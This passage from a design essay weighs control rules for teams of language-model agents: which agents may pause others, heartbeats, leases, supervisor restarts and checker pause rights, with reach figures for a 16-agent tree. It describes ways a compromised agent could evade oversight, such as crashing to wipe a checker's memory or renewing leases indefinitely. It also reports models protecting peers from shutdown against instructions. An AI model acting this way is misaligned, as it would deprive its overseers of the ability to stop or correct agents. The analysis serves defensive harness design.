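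Some siblings are harder to isolate than others, so a developer doesn't have to isolate them all to the same degree. Reader needs almost nothing from the others and produces only text, so it can easily have its own container, with no logins and no access to the project. Builder and Checker have to exchange code, but they can do that through commits. Checker's container can hold a copy of each commit without being able to write to Builder's files.

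## Comparing the rules: a compromised agent and a failed parent

A strict rule on control limits what a compromised agent can do to others, but it can leave no nearby agent able to stop one whose parent has crashed. A tree of 16 agents shows both effects. The root agent has three coordinators, each with four workers. One coordinator, called Parent, has the workers Reader, Builder, Checker and Writer, which writes the documentation.

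### How many others one compromised agent can control

Suppose an attacker compromises one of the 15 agents below the root, each with equal probability. The number of other agents it can then control depends on the rule:

| Who may control whom | Each of 12 workers reaches | Each of 3 coordinators reaches | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any agent controls any non-root agent | 14 | 14 | (168 + 42) / 15 = 14 |
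| The caller gets its parent's whole subtree | 3 | 14 | (36 + 42) / 15 = 5.2 |
| The caller gets its own descendants | 0 | 4 | (0 + 12) / 15 = 0.8 |
| Own descendants, and one checker per team may pause its teammates | 3 for a checker, 0 for the rest | 4 | (9 + 12) / 15 = 1.4 |

In the last row, pausing accounts for 9 / 15 = 0.6 of the average. OpenClaw's March flaw was a milder form of the mistake in the second row. It gave leaf agents their parent's scope but let coordinators keep their own, which would make the average (36 + 12) / 15 = 3.2.

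A compromised agent can't raise these numbers by steering other agents to use their own control rights. Under the second rule, for example, Reader can steer Builder, but Builder can control only agents on the same team.

Under the descent rule, the average reach depends on how deep the tree is, however wide it gets. Each agent can be controlled by every ancestor it has below the root, so the average reach is the average depth minus one. The coordinators are at depth 1 and the workers at depth 2, so the average reach is (3 × 1 + 12 × 2) / 15 − 1 = 0.8. It stays below 1 however many workers each coordinator has, and Claude Code's default limit of three layers would keep it below 2. If any agent may control any other, the average reach grows with every agent that joins.

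Assuming that every agent is equally likely to be compromised is a simplification, because workers that read strangers' text are easier to compromise than coordinators. If only workers are ever compromised, the four averages become 14, 3, 0 and 0.75. The count also leaves out persuasion and shared resources, so a worker with a score of 0 can still do harm. It gives equal weight to all targets, although control over Builder, which has a shell, is far more useful to an attacker than control over Writer.

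### When a coordinator hangs

Now suppose Parent hangs while its four workers keep going. Under strict descent, the workers can't stop one another, so any order to stop them has to come from above Parent.

In some designs, even the root can't give that order. SAM's *Agents Managing Agents* describes an open-source system for running coding agents in which only a task's direct parent can control it, not its siblings or grandparent. In the 16-agent tree, the root could stop Parent directly but would need a cascading stop to reach Builder. A pure capability system has the same problem, because Parent starts out with the only reference to Builder. The harness can fix this by giving the root a reference to every new agent when it is spawned.

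Such an override lets the root step in, but the root must first detect the problem. The usual method is a heartbeat, a short signal that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. *HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a smart-home system that uses heartbeats between language-model agents. A root agent takes the user's requests, and each manager agent below it looks after some of the devices. When a manager misses two heartbeats in a row, with a default setting of 60 seconds, the root marks it as unresponsive.

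The root then uses a shared log to sort the manager's unfinished work. It closes the tasks that the log confirms, and gives a task that was under way to another manager only if that manager can do it and the root can give new authorisation. One sibling can therefore take over another's work without having had power over that sibling.

A heartbeat shows that a program is running, but not that it is making progress. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) studies 147 failures on a platform where agents write and repair software. In one, a verifying agent made the same tool call 54 times in 11 minutes. Every call succeeded, so the error counters did not detect the loop, and it ended only when a person killed the run. The platform now also monitors progress, and one of its limits is four identical calls.

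But a progress check can be wrong too. An earlier version of the check compared the names of the failing checks from one repair attempt to the next. For some failures those names never changed, however many faults the agent had fixed, so the platform declared every such repair stalled on its third round. One run went from six working components to three. A root that automatically terminates "stalled" coordinators could make the same mistake with a healthy team.

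Neither method detects a compromised coordinator, which keeps sending heartbeats and may look busy. If the root does discover the compromise, the harness should freeze Parent first, then stop the other agents from the deepest upwards. Starting with the deepest agents is sensible after a crash, but here it would leave Parent free to give its remaining workers new orders.

### Leases, which end without an order

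The root may be busy or may have failed too. A lease covers this case because it expires without anyone having to act. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the term for rights held for a limited time. In the paper, a workstation keeps a copy of a file from a central server. It gets a lease of, say, ten seconds, during which the server won't change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation crashes, the server waits for the lease to run out.

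The same idea limits how long an orphaned agent can run. Suppose the harness lets each worker run for five minutes at a time and renews the lease only while the worker's parent is responding. If Parent hangs just after a renewal, Builder runs for at most five more minutes, plus any error in the clocks and the time it takes to stop its current command. In general:

time as an orphan ≤ lease term + clock error + time to stop

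As with short-lived tokens, a shorter term tightens the limit but needs more renewals. A small program can handle the renewals without calling a model. Gray and Cheriton found that, in their setting, ten-second leases made the server's total load only about 4.5% higher than leases that never expired.

Who renews a worker's lease matters more than the lease's length. If Parent renews the leases, they lapse when Parent hangs, but a compromised Parent can renew them forever. If the root renews them without checking on Parent, they never lapse. The harness should therefore require a recent heartbeat from Parent and also let any ancestor block the renewal.

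HearthNet puts leases on actions instead of agents. Before a manager can change a device, the root must issue a short-lived permit that names the manager, the device, the operation and the version of the shared records the manager relied on. The software that controls the device rejects any command without a matching permit. In live tests, the system refused all five outdated commands and all five expired or invalid permits, with no false refusals, though it had only four agents and about ten devices. A manager that has been cut off can still reason and spend money, but it can't change any device.

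Both designs assume that agents fail by crashing. Zhan and colleagues leave compromised agents out of scope, and Gray and Cheriton note that a machine with a slow clock may go on using a lease after the server considers it expired. For agents, the harness has to enforce the expiry itself, because a compromised Builder won't stop on its own. Pausing an agent on expiry is also less disruptive than terminating it. Parent may only have been waiting for a slow model, in which case its paused workers can carry on where they stopped.

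### Replacing the coordinator

Once Parent has gone, a replacement needs to know which workers exist and what they were doing, and that information is lost if it was only in Parent's conversation. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends that the runtime keep each task's identity, dependencies and acceptance conditions outside any worker's conversation. It also advises against reporting a cancellation as complete before it has been confirmed. If a cancellation is reported too early, the replacement might start a second Builder while the old one is still writing to the repository.

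*Prime Agent* (2026) describes a harness in which a background program owns all the agents' sessions. The harness keeps a stable record of each session's parent, which makes orphans easy to find. But sessions keep running when the user's program disconnects, so orphans don't disappear by themselves.

In the default display mode, Claude Code's teammates share the lead's process, so they can't keep running after it ends. In the mode that gives each teammate its own terminal pane, Anthropic warns that a terminal session may keep running after the main one ends, and tells users how to find it and end it by hand. The fixed lead protects the team from a compromised teammate that tries to promote itself, but if the lead fails, the user has to start a new team.

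### Siblings that restart together

Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, has dealt with failed processes for decades. As Erlang's *Supervisor Behaviour* explains, a supervisor is a process that starts, monitors and stops its children, and the programmer chooses what it does when one of them fails. Suppose a supervisor started Reader, Builder, Checker and Writer in that order, and Builder crashes:

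| Strategy | Siblings the supervisor stops | Processes it then starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `one_for_one` | None | Builder |
| `rest_for_one` | Checker and Writer | Builder, Checker and Writer |
| `one_for_all` | Reader, Checker and Writer | All four |

Builder's failure can therefore end Checker's run, although Builder has no right to give Checker orders. Like the forwarder, the supervisor is ordinary code, so instructions on a web page can't influence it. An agent harness could supervise a team of agents in the same way, while the coordinator's model decides what the work should be.

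But supervision gives siblings some indirect power over each other. By default, a supervisor tolerates one restart in five seconds. If a child needs another within that time, the supervisor terminates all its children and then itself, and the supervisor above either restarts it or terminates too. An attacker who can make Reader crash at will, perhaps with an enormous web page, could stop Builder, Checker and Writer this way, even under `one_for_one`. If the crashes continue, they could terminate the whole tree.

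Erlang's designers meant the limit to stop endless restarts, and it works well for ordinary bugs. For a team of agents, it would be safer to give up only on Reader. Erlang allows this too, because the programmer can mark a child as "temporary" so that the supervisor never restarts it.

Restarting siblings together can also help a compromised Builder destroy evidence. If Checker has just found a fault and Builder crashes on purpose, `one_for_all` restarts Checker with an empty conversation. Checker should therefore record each finding outside its own memory immediately. Under `rest_for_one`, the developer can also start Checker before Builder, so that Builder's crashes don't restart Checker.

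Agents don't restart as cleanly as Erlang processes. A new Reader won't have the hostile instruction in its conversation, but it will read that instruction again if its task sends it back to the same page. Effects of the old run may also survive. Shaikh and colleagues describe a component that kept failing a test because a log still held events from its earlier runs. The component was correct, and no change to its code could have made it pass.

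### Should a checker be able to stop its siblings?

The argument for giving Checker a right over Builder is mostly about time. Suppose Builder is deleting five files a second, and Checker sees it. If Checker can pause Builder directly, almost no more files are lost. Zhan and colleagues measured one to five seconds for each model call along a chain of agents, so if Checker has to ask Parent first, Builder could delete up to 25 more files. If Parent has hung and the root needs a minute to notice, Builder deletes 300.

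This assumes that Checker notices quickly. Gosmar and Dahl (2025), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested agents that watch other agents' messages for attacks. Their better detector, a 12-billion-parameter model on a laptop, needed more than nine seconds per message. At that speed, Builder would have deleted about 47 files before Checker could act, so the few seconds Checker saves by not asking Parent would matter less. The model would run faster on a larger computer. Simple pattern-matching took under a thousandth of a second but caught only 26% of the attacks.

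A permission check on deletions would stop Builder before it deleted the first file, without Checker having to react. The case for a pause right is therefore strongest where nobody foresaw the harm, or where each action looks harmless but the damage builds up over several.

When the harness pauses an agent, it also has to suspend any command the agent is running. Anthropic says that Claude Code teammates finish their current request or tool call before they shut down. If Builder is running a single command that deletes an entire folder, a pause that waits for the command to finish would come too late to save the folder.

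Checker may instead be the compromised agent. If it had the right to pause its three teammates, it could halt the team's work. The danger is worse if they can also pause Checker, because a compromised Builder could then pause it and continue unmonitored. Any such right should therefore let a checker pause the agents it checks, but never let them pause the checker.

An honest checker can also do harm by being wrong. Gosmar and Dahl's detector caught 84% of attacks and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless messages. Half the messages in their test were attacks. If only 10 in 1,000 were, the same rates would give about 8 correct alarms and 113 false ones, so 93% of Checker's pauses would be mistakes. Gosmar and Dahl wrote their harmless messages to be difficult to judge, so real ones may be easier. Even so, a checker that pauses a sibling at every alarm could easily do more harm than it prevents.

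In 12 of the incidents Shaikh and colleagues reported, the platform's own safeguards blocked correct work, and each time the component either failed or used up its repair budget. In one case, a fault in two components led the platform to reopen five, and the agents responsible for the other three broke working code. This is a good reason not to let Checker give Builder instructions, since a mistaken instruction can make Builder damage its own work, while a mistaken pause only delays it.

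Checker may also fail to use its right. According to *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, models often act to protect another model from shutdown, even against their instructions.

### Four ways to limit the right

Under the **pause without terminate** rule, Builder keeps its conversation and can resume, so most mistakes are reversible. The forwarder described earlier can enforce this rule. But pausing Builder in the middle of a database change may still leave the database locked for everyone else.

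Under **parent confirmation**, Checker reports and Parent decides whether to act. Gosmar and Dahl divide the work this way, with watching agents that raise alarms and a coordinator that can quarantine the sender. A compromised Checker then controls no other agent directly. But Parent has to judge all 121 alarms in the example above, and if Parent has hung, nothing gets paused. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that people given too many approval requests start approving them by reflex. They recommend limiting each reviewer's load and having the system slow down or pause its less important agents when that limit is exceeded.

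If the rule requires two siblings to agree, the harness pauses Builder only when two of them, such as Checker and Writer, both ask for it, so one compromised sibling can't pause Builder alone. If the two made their mistakes independently, false alarms in the example would fall from 113 to about 13, while correct alarms would fall only from 8 to 7.

The siblings' judgements probably won't be independent. When Gosmar and Dahl ran their better detector twice on the same 1,000 messages, it gave exactly the same answers. A second sibling with that model, prompt and input would add nothing. Using different models helps, but their errors still overlap. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

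Pairing two very different detectors can reduce correct detections as well as false alarms. When Gosmar and Dahl required their pattern-matching rules to agree with the model, false alarms dropped from 57 to 23, but correct detections dropped from 419 to 130. The siblings should also vote before they see each other's answers. Agents that copy a teammate's cheating may also copy its vote, and a compromised Checker could persuade Writer to join in.

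Under automatic expiry, a pause ends after five minutes unless Parent extends it. Expiry alone does little to limit a compromised Checker, which can pause Builder again immediately. If Checker may pause each teammate only once an hour, each teammate loses at most 5 minutes in 60, or about 8% of its time. But expiry also helps a compromised Builder, which can wait out the pause while Parent is busy. The harness could let Builder resume its other work but keep the suspect operation blocked until Parent or the root has looked at it.

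These limits work well together. For instance, Checker could immediately pause Builder for a short time, and Parent could then confirm or cancel the pause. The first response would no longer have to wait for Parent's approval, though each false alarm would still take some of Parent's attention.

### The rules side by side

The reach figures in the table are the averages for the 16-agent tree. An audit has to cover every pair in which a non-root agent may control another, and the table gives the number of these pairs when the rule determines it. The other entries are judgements about a typical harness.

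| Rule | Reach | Availability | Load on the parent | Ease of audit | Ease of revocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any agent controls any non-root agent | 14 | Anyone can stop an orphan, but one bad agent can stop everyone | Low | Poor: 210 pairs | Poor: the developer must change the rule or remove the tool |
| Parent's whole subtree | 5.2 | Workers can stop each other if their coordinator hangs, or for no reason | Low | Poor: 78 pairs | Poor: the same |
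| Own descendants only | 0.8 | Workers under a hung coordinator run until someone above acts | High | Good: 12 pairs, all visible in the tree | Good: an ancestor removes the control right |
| Own descendants, with leases | 0.8 | Orphans stop by themselves, but a missed heartbeat can stop healthy workers | High, though a program can handle renewals | Good: 12 pairs and a log of renewals | Good: an ancestor blocks the renewal |
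| Checker may also pause teammates | 1.4, of which 0.6 is pausing | Works while the parent is busy, but a bad checker can halt the team | Medium | Fair: 21 pairs, 9 of them between siblings | Good: the parent switches off the forwarder |
| The same, with expiry and an hourly limit | 1.4, of which 0.6 is brief pausing | A bad checker costs each teammate about 8% of its time, but harmful work may resume | Medium | Fair: 21 pairs, and the timers | Good: the same switch |
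| Pause only after the parent confirms | 0.8 | No pause while the parent hangs | Highest | Good: the log holds the request and the decision | Good: the parent stops accepting requests |
| Pause if two siblings agree | 0.8 for one compromised agent | Needs two siblings that are working and notice the harm | Medium | Fair: the log must link both votes | Fair: the parent removes a voter, which may leave too few |
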